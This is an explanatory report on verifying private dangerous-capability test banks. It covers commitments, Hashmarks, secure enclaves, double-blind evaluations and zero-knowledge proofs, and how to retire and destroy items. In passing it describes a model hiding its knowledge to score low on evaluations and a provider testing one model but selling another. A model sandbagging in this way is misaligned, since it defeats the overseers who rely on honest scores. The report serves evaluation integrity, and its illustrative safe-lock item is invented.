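Reviewers who visit a closed item bank still have to trust that its owner hasn't rewritten the worst items just before the visit, or redrawn the sample in private until a good one came up. Cryptography can prevent both without showing the items to anyone else. Special hardware can also let a developer's model answer questions that the developer never sees.

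### Hashes and commitments

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters however long the text is. The same text always gives the same hash, but moving one comma changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

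An evaluator can publish the hash of item 212 today and show the text to a reviewer next year. The reviewer hashes the text, and if the result matches the published value, the text has not changed since the hash was published. The published hash is called a commitment. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares a commitment to a locked box. Nobody can see inside, the owner cannot change the contents after handing the box over, and the owner can later supply the key.

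A plain hash does not hide a text well if someone can guess the text. If the evaluator publishes the hash of an answer key that is a single letter from (a) to (d), anyone can hash all four letters and see which one matches. A long item may be no safer if a public report has printed most of it. If the report redacted only the name of a safe, for example, a burglar could try one name after another in the gap until the hash matched.

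To prevent this, the evaluator adds a salt, a long random string, to the item before hashing it:

C = H(salt + item)

Here H is the hash function and C is the commitment. The evaluator keeps the salt secret until revealing the item. A salt of 128 random bits has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker who guessed the item exactly could not confirm the guess. Each item needs its own salt, because opening a commitment reveals its salt, and a shared salt would let an attacker check guesses about the other items.

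The commitment should cover the question, the answer key and the rubric together. If it covered only the question, the evaluator could change the rubric after seeing the model's replies.

### One published value for 400 items

Rajore and colleagues suggest that the owner of a private benchmark commit to every item separately. An auditor then picks item numbers at random, and the owner opens the commitments to those items. The owner can't replace a bad item after learning that the auditor has picked it, so the sampling limits in the previous section hold even if the owner wants to cheat.

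A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces the 400 commitments to one short value. The evaluator lists them in order and hashes each neighbouring pair together, which leaves 200 hashes. Pairing and hashing those leaves 100, and after nine rounds a single hash remains, called the root. For a bank of four items, it would be

root = H( H(C₁ + C₂) + H(C₃ + C₄) )

To open item 3, the evaluator shows the reviewer the item's text and salt, along with C₄ and H(C₁ + C₂). The reviewer calculates C₃, combines it with the other two values and checks that the result matches the published root. In the bank of 400, this takes at most nine extra hashes, or 288 bytes, and they reveal nothing about the other items.

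The evaluator can then use a public draw to choose the sample. Before the draw, the evaluator publishes the root, the number of items and a rule for picking 60 of them. The evaluator also names a future event that nobody involved controls, such as next Saturday's national lottery. The rule might be to hash the winning numbers together with 1, then with 2, and so on, and turn each hash into an item number. After the draw, anyone can work out which 60 items the reviewers should see, although only the reviewers see the items themselves.

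If 40 of the 400 items are defective, the owner now gets only one draw, with about a 1 in 960 chance of a clean sample, instead of as many draws as a computer can make. This protection requires the owner to publish only one root. An owner who secretly registered 1,000 roots, each with the items in a different order, could wait for the draw and then produce any root that gave a clean sample. Reviewers should also count an item as defective if the owner refuses to open it. Otherwise the owner could call every bad item too hazardous to show.

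A commitment alone does not stop an owner from committing to a good bank, passing the review and then testing the model with different questions. Rajore and colleagues propose that the owner give the same commitment to the auditor and the model's developer, and then prove that the test used the committed items. A computer that both sides trust could do this by checking each item against the root before giving it to the model.

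### Hashmarks

Hashes can also mark a test without anyone publishing the answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, sets out a procedure for questions on subjects such as bioterrorism:

1. Several experts each write questions with short answers. They hash the answers, using the question as the salt, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they feel sure of, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
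3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers.
5. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers and counts the matches.

The second and third steps amount to blind re-answering, and the auditor can carry them out without ever reading an answer.

The method works only for questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because different wordings of the same answer have entirely different hashes. "The last four digits of the serial number" and "the serial number's last four digits" would not match, for example. Item 212 asks for an explanation, so the writer would have to change it, perhaps to ask which four digits open a Brannock-Vale 7 with the serial number 40718263 when its drum has stopped between two notches. The answer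 is 3628, the last four digits from right to left.

There are only 10,000 four-digit codes, so if each hash takes 0.1 seconds, a burglar can try them all in under 17 minutes. Once he saw 3628 next to 40718263, he would soon guess the rest of the method.

A question with a million plausible answers is not much better. At 0.1 seconds per guess, one processor can try them all in about 28 hours, and an attacker will on average need only half that time. Bricman therefore recommends a hash function that is deliberately slow and uses a lot of memory. With his example settings, one processor core computes about one hash a minute. A million guesses would then take about 1.9 years on one core, though an attacker with 100 cores could finish in a week. Hashing 400 answers would take a developer less than seven hours on one core.

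The salt can't stop this kind of guessing because it is the question, which everyone can read. It only prevents an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes against every question. The owner of a commitment can keep the salt secret until opening the commitment, but a hashmark (Bricman's name for such a benchmark) needs a public salt so that anyone can check an answer at any time.

AI models make guessing faster. If the correct answer is among the 100 that a model ranks as most likely, an attacker can test them all in 10 seconds at the faster speed or 100 minutes at the slower one. Bricman accepts that slow hashing and salting are his method's only defences against this. He argues that the aim is to make the attack less attractive than other ways of finding the answer, and that a model that finds the answer in a few guesses already had some of the knowledge. The second point is reasonable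 as a comment on the model, but an attacker who has 100 possible answers and no way to choose between them gains a great deal when the published hash identifies the right one.

A hashmark is therefore a public answer checker with no limit on attempts. Unlike a detailed rubric, however, it gives an attacker no partial credit to guide a search or train a model, because the hash of a nearly correct answer is no closer to the right hash than that of a wild guess.

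Hashmarks also leave the questions public. Anyone can read that a Brannock-Vale 7 has a weakness when its drum stops, which is much of what item 212 reveals. Hashmarks suit subjects where the questions are harmless and only the answers are dangerous. Bricman adds that the method can't make a model answer honestly, so a model that hides its knowledge will score low.

### Trusted execution environments

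A different technique, the trusted execution environment or enclave, can also hide the questions from the developer. An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how enclaves work. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so an operator who examined the memory would find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

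Encrypted memory does not protect the questions if the program inside sends them to the developer, so the evaluator needs to know what code is running before sending anything. The enclave records a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the basic firmware to the test program. The chip then signs these hashes to produce an attestation, which is evidence of which code is running. The evaluator sends a fresh random number for the attestation to include, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation, and then compares the hashes with the expected ones.

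Unless people can read the source code and build exactly the same program from it, the evaluator can tell from the expected hashes only that some fixed program is running, not what it does.

Everyone still has to trust the manufacturer. Part of the chip's software is secret, and if the chip's secret signing keys leaked, an impostor could sign false attestations. Trask and colleagues argue that the operator and the manufacturer would have to collude to cheat a user, which is unlikely if neither gains much. Enclaves can also have unintended weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on them, including side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes.

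### What enclaves cost

Rajore and colleagues built a system that supports five ways to run a private test. Three depend on trusting the model's owner, the owner of the questions or a third party. The fourth uses an enclave. The fifth uses secure multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange scrambled messages to calculate a result together without either learning the other's data.

They timed several models. These are the figures for Llama 2 7B, a small language model, on a set of 5,153 questions:

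| Arrangement | Seconds per question | Data sent for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 | 26 GB |
| Multi-party computation | 12.3 | 199,000 GB |

The enclave added about 1% to the time for this model. For the three other models in the comparison, it added between 2% and 18%, with the most for the smallest language model. Multi-party computation took about 230 times as long as the third party's computer. At that rate, 100 safe questions would take only 20 minutes, but the two computers would exchange nearly 4,000 GB of data. With this method, nobody needs to trust a chip manufacturer, but both sides must know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both follow the procedure honestly.

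Schnabl and colleagues designed a fuller audit. The model's provider and the auditor each check the enclave's attestation and send it encrypted files. The enclave runs the auditor's program on the model and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log. The provider can then serve the model to customers from another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log. This lets customers confirm that they are using the model the auditor tested. Without this last step, a provider could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one.

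The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's enclaves, which could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with ordinary machines:

| Machine | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor (CPU) | $5.80 | 1.84 |
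| Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Their introduction gives the cost of the enclave as 2.2 times that of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure agrees with the table, but the second compares the plain CPU with the GPU. The enclave actually cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because it could not use a GPU itself.

For a small bank of hazardous items, these multiples hardly matter. Answering 100 safe questions at 300 tokens (word fragments) each costs $1.74 on the enclave and 4 cents on the GPU. The enclave takes four and a half hours, which is tolerable.

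A more serious problem is that the full model did not fit, so Schnabl and colleagues had to store its weights less precisely. The smaller version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the version on the GPU. If scores on a dangerous-capability evaluation fell as much, a model over the threshold could appear to be under it. An attestation can prove that the smaller model came from the larger one, but not that the two are equally capable.

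They also point out that an auditor could run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. That makes the result more trustworthy but puts the questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave would expose them.

### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

GPUs that can run as part of an enclave avoid most of the speed penalty. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of one such GPU. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. They used only public material, with GPT-2, an old model, standing in for Anthropic's model and five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio standing in for the institute's items.

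Each side first provided a mock version of its material, so that a researcher could write the evaluation program without seeing the real material. Both sides then read and approved the program, and the enclave ran it. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds were spent moving the files, running the test and returning the results.

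The trial used only five questions and a tiny model, so it could show little about speed. It was more useful as practice in how two organisations agree on a program. The setup also let the researcher see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer cannot see the test items and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. Two evaluators tested the model separately.

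The first was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit. Its prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry body MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

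According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them, and its staff decrypted and graded the replies. This keeps the replies out of the developer's API logs.

The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues gives a workflow in seven steps:

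1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, the evaluator gathers the items and the evaluation code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model or the items, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
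5. Both upload their code and their secret material.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

The code under review may contain trade secrets, so the design lets either side black out parts of its own code. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve the code without reading all of it.

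The trial did not fully achieve this. Google's code used proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. The enclave's operating system was open-source, but outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

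These three limits are more serious together than separately. An enclave is supposed to protect a user from a dishonest cloud provider, but here the cloud provider belonged to the company whose model was being tested. AVERI had to rely on Google for the machine, for part of the code and for confirmation that the rest was as promised. Writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them. This still protects the prompts considerably better than sending them through an ordinary API.

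Using an independent cloud provider and attestation service would solve part of the problem, but Google would then have to place the weights on another company's machines, protected by the same kind of enclave it asked AVERI to trust.

The trial produced no public score, so the public learned that the method works but nothing about how safe the model is. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a secondary account, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. It also quotes Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, as saying that the institute took no payment for the work.

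AVERI's staff graded the replies themselves, outside the enclave, so an attestation of the enclave's software could not show whether they graded well. An evaluator could move the grading inside the enclave, but then a program would have to do it.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as a measure of how well a system resists prompts meant to elicit dangerous or illegal behaviour, so this was not a test of dangerous capabilities in the sense of item 212 either. A model that refuses everything does well, whatever its capabilities. The same enclave could run harder items, and Isaac and colleagues expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity and government evaluations.

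Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU. Larger models need many connected GPUs, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. The timing of messages between GPUs might then reveal secrets about the model, according to the account of the 2024 trial. The 2026 report cites NVIDIA's figure of a slowdown of less than 5% and says computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review take much more effort.

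### Zero-knowledge proofs and P4Bench

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a mathematical statement is true without revealing why, and anyone can check it by computer. Similarly, a locksmith can open a safe while the owner looks away, which proves that he knows the combination without revealing it.

*P4Bench*, a paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies this to benchmarks. The problems are published and the answers are kept private. A developer whose model solves a problem submits a proof that the answer is correct, which anyone can verify without learning the answer. Future models can't memorise the unpublished answers, and the public doesn't have to trust an organiser to mark the test.

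They tried this on two kinds of problem. In Boolean satisfiability, the model receives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and must find values that meet them all. In a discrete logarithm problem, it might have to find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 3^4, or 81. With larger numbers, the problem is very hard to solve but still easy to check, so the benchmark needs no answer key.

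Free-text hazardous items lack these properties. A proof needs an exact rule that a program can apply, whereas marking item 212 means judging whether an explanation covers four points. Replacing the rubric with a simulation of the lock would supply an exact rule, but the public would need to see that rule to understand what a proof established, and a burglar could use the published simulation to test methods until one worked. The method also makes the problems public, so it exposes as much of a question as Hashmarks does.

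A proof that an answer is correct also doesn't by itself establish that the model found it, since an engineer might have solved the problem with ordinary software. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, however, a developer is more likely to understate the model's ability than to exaggerate it, because a developer who wants to look safe can submit fewer proofs.

Other zero-knowledge methods prove that a particular model produced a particular score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposes that a developer could do this on a private benchmark and publish only a hash of the questions. Outsiders could then check whether a new model did better than the old one on the same test. The paper concedes that a score on an unknown test is "information-free in a vacuum". The developer also needs the questions to produce the proof, so this method hides them only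 from the public.

A proof that a developer had trained a model without the test items would be more useful against contamination, but it is a long way off for large language models because proving every training step is impractical with current techniques. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a fairly small image model.

### What the methods leave to human reviewers

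The table sets these methods against the four questions that reviewers of a closed bank have to answer.

| Method | Are the answer keys correct? | Do the items measure the claimed ability? | Was the reported test the one used? | Was it scored fairly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments with a public draw | Only if reviewers check the opened items | Only if reviewers judge the opened items | Yes, if the test is tied to the same root | No |
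| Hashmarks | Partly, since several experts had to agree | Outsiders can read the questions and judge | Yes, for anyone who can put the questions to the model | Yes, except that it rejects correct answers in other words |
| Enclave with attestation | No | No | Yes, if outsiders can check the software and the hashes | It identifies the marking program but does not show that the program is good |
| P4Bench | Yes, because a public rule replaces the key | Outsiders can read the problems and judge | The problems are public, but a proof does not identify the model | Yes, for the answers submitted |

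No method in the table shows by itself that an item measures what its owner claims. For example, the evaluator could commit to 400 questions about ordering springs, open any 60 of them, run the test in an enclave and publish a valid attestation.

An enclave could help people look for such faults. Rajore and colleagues point out that an auditor can run any automated check inside it and see only the result. For example, a language model inside the enclave could read all 400 items, answer each without the key, and report how many keys looked wrong and how many questions concerned the drum. This would give a hazardous bank the kind of AI review that found so many errors in FrontierMath, without sending the items to an AI company. Human experts would still have to read some flagged and some unflagged items to find out how often the model was right.

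## Retiring, archiving and destroying items

Reviewers can check an item, in person or with the help of cryptography, only while a copy of it exists. Once the evaluator has retired a hazardous item, that copy no longer produces scores, but a thief could still use it. The owner has six choices and can combine some of them:

| Choice | Main benefit | Main drawback | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
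| Keep it sealed | The owner can recheck old scores | The owner must guard it for as long as it is dangerous | Collaborations Pharmaceuticals kept its list of toxic molecules encrypted and offline |
| Give it to a custodian | The archive can outlast the owner | Another organisation holds a copy | IBBIS manages access to hazardous protein-design data |
| Reuse it to test safeguards | It shows whether a new model refuses the question | More companies see it | SecureBio shares its BioTIER prompts with developers for this purpose |
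| Publish a redacted version | Readers learn what kind of test it was | They cannot check the answer key | *BioDisclose* generalises its scenarios |
| Publish it in full after review | Anyone can look for mistakes | Nobody can undo the release | LSAC publishes retired law-school exams |
| Destroy it | Nobody can steal it | Nobody can recheck it | Companies and governments erase other confidential data |

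None of these examples concerns a retired item from a dangerous-capability evaluation, so applying their practices to such items is a proposal.

An item that every new model can answer no longer separates capable models from the rest, but it is still useful for testing safeguards. A developer can use it to check whether a model refuses or a filter blocks the reply. A refusal would show much less if the model didn't know the answer. Because a developer could train a model to refuse the exact question, the evaluator should reword it for each test.

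### Sealed archives and custodians

A sealed archive may have to outlast the organisation that made it. An evaluator that runs out of money might sell its computers, or leave the archive to an administrator who doesn't know what it contains. A custodian, such as a government institute, can take the archive under a contract that names a successor and specifies who may open it and why.

The owner can also prevent any one custodian from opening the archive alone. The owner encrypts the items and divides the key among three organisations so that any two can rebuild it. A method by the cryptographer Adi Shamir relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

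y = 7 + 3x

The custodians receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, which is the value of y at x = 0, but one custodian alone can't because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so one point reveals nothing about the key.

Suppose a key is split among three custodians so that any two shares recover it. If each custodian has an independent 5% chance of losing their share over ten years, the chance of losing the key is about 0.7% (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). The same calculation applies to leaks. A single custodian holding the whole key would have a 5% chance of losing it and a 5% chance of leaking it. Two custodians who conspire can still recover the key, and the encrypted archive still needs backups.

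### When the danger declines

An item becomes less dangerous when the weakness it describes disappears or a new defence makes that weakness less useful. Publishing it also does less harm once the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

If an item describes a flaw in banking software, the software's maker can send one patch to every customer, and usually announces which versions contain the fix. The patch also makes the flaw less secret, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. After that, sealing the item protects customers who haven't installed the patch only from attackers who can't make that comparison.

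The danger falls more slowly than the number of unrepaired machines, because an attacker may need only one. If the maker of the Brannock-Vale 7 replaces 20% of the remaining safes each year, about 11% (0.8^10) are still in use after ten years. A burglar who checks 20 banks that once had one then has a 90% chance of finding at least one still in use. With software, an attacker can use a program to search the internet for unpatched machines, so even a small remainder is easy to find.

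An item about making a pathogen more dangerous has no comparable fix. Scientists would have to develop and test a vaccine or drug, manufacturers would have to produce it, and it would protect only the people who received it. The danger may also grow as laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and AI models get better at supplying steps that the item leaves out. The owner should expect to guard such an item indefinitely or destroy it. Some biological items are more like the one about the bank. For example, if an item describes a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, the companies that do the screening can update their software.

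Expiry dates suit repairable weaknesses best. The Frontier Model Forum lets evaluators share details of a model's weakness more widely after a fix or a set time, but its guidance gives no such term for private datasets, which include item banks. A fixed release date would be reckless for the pathogen item. But without a date, nobody has to look at an item again, and harmless ones may stay secret for decades. A review date avoids both problems. The owner could re-examine each item every two years, and sooner after a patch, a new treatment or a leak. The review might lead to release or stricter protection.

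### A procedure for three safe items

An owner could take these steps with each retired item:

1. Find out whether a law, a contract or an open investigation requires the text. If so, seal the item until the duty ends.
2. Ask experts whether the item would still help an attacker, given everything else that is public. If not, publish it.
3. If it would help an attacker, publish a redacted version or statistics where these would be useful to readers.
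4. Ask whether anyone still needs the full text to recheck a score, compare models or test safeguards. If so, seal it and set a review date. Use a custodian if the danger may outlast the owner.
5. If nobody needs the text, have someone outside the team confirm this, and then destroy it.

Item 17 in the safe bank is a question about what a timing drum does. Any book on safes explains this, and every recent model answers correctly. The experts check that the item does not complete a method when combined with items already published, and the owner then publishes it.

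Item 212 would still help a burglar, because banks still own Brannock-Vale 7 safes. The item's owner publishes the version with placeholders and keeps the original sealed, because published scores depend on the original and developers can use it to test safeguards. The next review is in two years, or earlier if the maker announces that it has replaced the last of the safes.

Item 305 describes the same fault as item 212 in different words. The evaluator tried it once in a pilot, and no published score depends on it. Keeping it gives a thief a second chance to find the method, while a reviewer would learn almost nothing from it beyond what item 212 shows. The owner should destroy item 305 unless a law requires keeping its text.

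The fourth step is the hardest, because nobody knows what a future investigator will need. Destruction can't be undone, so an owner in real doubt has reason to seal the item and reconsider at the next review.

### Clear, purge and destroy

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, and the text stays on the drive until something overwrites it. Sanitisation makes stored data unrecoverable, whether by overwriting it, erasing its encryption key or destroying the medium. The main American guidelines on it are SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cover confidential data of all kinds and were not written for AI tests. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, describe three methods in a public draft of the current revision:

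- **Clear** overwrites all the storage that a user can reach, or resets the device to its factory state. It defeats simple attempts to recover the data through the device's ordinary connection.
- **Purge** uses stronger techniques, such as special erasure commands built into the drive, so that even an advanced laboratory cannot recover the data. The drive may remain usable.
- **Destroy** makes recovery equally infeasible and also ruins the medium, for example by melting or burning it.

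Chandramouli and Hibbard published the final version in September 2025. It keeps all three methods, according to Blancco, a company that sells erasure software.

Clearing is too weak for a bank of hazardous items. A drive may contain 1,024 GB of storage but let its user reach only 900 GB, and old data can remain in the other 124 GB. Flash-based drives also spread data across the memory to reduce wear, so overwriting a file may leave an earlier copy intact. Some older procedures overwrote a drive up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection.

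Cruder methods can also fail. Demagnetising a drive does not reliably erase flash memory, and shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Because modern drives store data so densely, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding them only for the least sensitive information. They allow it for paper, which cannot be cleared or purged.

Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging. The owner stores the items only in encrypted form and later permanently erases the key, which usually takes a fraction of a second. The encrypted items remain, but nobody can read them. In cloud storage, where the owner can't reach the physical drives, this may be the only workable method.

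If the owner stored the items unencrypted first, a readable copy may survive on the drive after the key is erased. The owner also has to erase every copy of the key, including the spare kept in case the first was lost. If any two of three custodians can rebuild the key, at least two must erase their shares, and the owner has to trust that they did.

An item may stay dangerous for longer than its encryption stays secure. If someone breaks the encryption algorithm in 30 years, an old backup becomes readable. By then the flaw in the banking software will hardly matter, but the pathogen item might still be dangerous. For items like that, the owner should also destroy the drives where possible.

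An owner who encrypted each item with its own key could destroy one item by erasing its key and keep the rest readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer to sanitise a whole device, because data from one part of a drive may have spilled into another. They add that a drive can encrypt different parts with different keys, which allows partial erasure.

### Copies that survive deletion

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its sensitive data is. An item bank's owner may not, because copies can remain in many places:

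- backups, including old ones in another building
- files and printouts that authors, graders and reviewers kept
- transcripts, where a correct reply to item 212 gives the method
- developers' logs of questions and replies
- test environments that an evaluator preserved after an incident
- copies that other researchers received through managed access
- models that someone trained on the items or the replies

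Erasing one scenario completely from *BioDisclose* would mean finding 100 records, one for each of 20 prompts on each of five models, as well as any files that the human graders kept. For every request, *BioDisclose* records the prompt's identifier, the model, the status of the response, any text returned and the grade. The record format also has fields for the scenario's critical details and the points to verify in a reply, which together resemble a rubric.

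Suppose 20 copies of item 212 exist and the owner has an independent 95% chance of finding and erasing each one. The chance that none survives is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Sanitising a drive does not erase the items from a model that has learned them. An evaluator who trained an automatic reviewer on the bank can erase the reviewer too. If a commercial model was trained on the items, its developer could withdraw it or try unlearning, which further training may reverse. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The engineers who wrote item 212 will also remember how the fault works.

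### What a destruction certificate proves

After sanitising a device, the person responsible can complete a certificate. The details Chandramouli and Hibbard list for it include the device's maker, model and serial number, the sanitisation method and tool, and the verification method. Whoever checked the work also gives their name and signature, with the date and place.

Verification checks that an erasure finished properly, while validation determines whether the data can still be recovered. A drive can report that it has overwritten everything while its hidden areas still contain a test item, so the erasure would pass verification but should fail validation.

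If the signer is honest and competent, the certificate shows which device went through which process, and on what date. None of the listed details identifies the files on the device, so the certificate alone does not show that item 212 was on it. It also cannot show that no copy exists elsewhere. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that unless an organisation tracks its devices throughout their lives, its certificates will not account for the devices it missed.

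According to NIST, the final revision focuses less on individual decisions about erasure and more on a programme for the whole organisation. For an item bank, this programme could begin with an inventory that lists each item's number and the devices that hold the item, but not its text. The owner could match each certificate to the inventory and ask every outside holder for a signed statement of deletion. A missing statement would at least show where a copy might remain.

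### The case against destruction

If every copy disappeared, nobody could correct an old score. Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath and reported corrected scores about a year and a half after the launch, which was possible only because it still had the problems. An evaluator who had destroyed the safe items after a year would have been unable to correct any mistakes in the results.

Destroying items also makes it harder to compare old and new models. If last year's model scored 50% on items that no longer exist and this year's scores 70% on new ones, the new items may be easier. Educational testers often address this problem by including some of the same items in both tests. An evaluator could keep 40 of the safe items for that purpose and destroy the other 360. But such a small archive would allow only rough comparisons, because a score on 40 items has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage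 points.

Investigators may need the items after an incident. Suppose a burglar uses an AI model to open a Brannock-Vale 7 a year after an evaluator cleared that model. Without the items and transcripts, investigators could not check whether the test covered his method or how the model replied, so they could not tell whether the test was bad or the model had changed since. An evaluator who knew that the test was bad would have a motive to destroy it, so whoever approves destroying a test should not work for the team that wrote it.

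These reasons for keeping items usually weaken with time, while the cumulative risk of a leak grows. If an archive has a 1% chance of leaking each year, its chance of leaking within 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. By then few people will want to recheck the score of a model that nobody uses. For a lasting hazard such as the pathogen item, there is a reasonable case for sealing it for a decade or two and then destroying it. Destroying it in the first year would remove the evidence when people are most likely to need it.

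### Records that the law may require

The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who sign to keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including results and strategies, for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. A developer that used the same items to test one model for release in 2026 and another for release in 2029 would have to keep the second description until at least 2039. The code's transparency chapter also sets a ten-year period for general documentation about each model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

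The ten-year rule in the safety chapter covers a description of the evaluation and does not mention the test items. Taken alone, it would let a developer destroy item 212 and keep an account of the test, but the developer would still have to check the code's other reporting duties. The safety chapter also lists secure release of evaluation data to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these records, as one way to show that results are reproducible. A developer that had destroyed the data would lose this option.

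Under a separate rule for serious incidents, developers must keep the relevant information for at least five years from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later. This includes an analysis of the cause that describes the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them. If an agent caused serious harm while working on a test item, those inputs could include the item's text.

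Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that American government agencies may destroy federal records only by procedures set in law, and they advise owners to consult records officers before sanitising anything. Items written by the government centre that helped produce the DualChem chemistry questions could count as federal records. In that case, the centre could not erase them just because they had become dangerous to keep.

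### What people can still check afterwards

An owner who destroys the items can keep other evidence about the test:

| What the owner keeps | What people can still check | What they can no longer check |
|---|---|---|
| The commitments and the published root | Whether the list of 400 commitments is the original one | What any item asked |
| The salts | Whether a copy that turns up later is genuine | Items of which no copy survives |
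| Results for each item | Averages, margins of error and discrimination | Whether the answer keys were right |
| Reviewers' reports | What the reviewers did and concluded | Whether they overlooked a fault |

The owner could keep records of destroyed items in the redacted form that *BioDisclose* uses, which omits the prompts and replies but keeps the identifiers, response statuses and grades. For example, if item 212 had negative discrimination, a later reader could see that its answer key was suspect but could never find out what was wrong with it.

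If the owner keeps an item's salt after destroying the item, investigators can still check a copy that survives by accident. Suppose that, two years after the owner destroys item 212, they find what looks like its text on a former grader's computer. They can hash the text with the salt and see whether the result matches the commitment. If the owner has erased the salt too, they have no practical way to tell the original from a forgery.

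Keeping a salt carries a small risk, because a thief who has it can use the commitment to check guesses at the text missing from a redacted version. The thief would need the exact wording of the question, key and rubric, which is hard to guess if the redaction removed whole sentences but easy if it removed only a name. The owner could leave the salts with a custodian. At 128 bits each, all 400 take up only 6,400 bytes.

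Destruction also complicates later reviews. If the owner has destroyed 40 of the original 400 items, a random sample of 60 from the original list will include six destroyed items on average. Reviewers need a way to tell planned destruction from a refusal to open a bad item, and an owner could also destroy bad items and call it routine. The owner should therefore let reviewers sample the full bank before destroying anything, then publish the item numbers of whatever is destroyed, with the date and reason.
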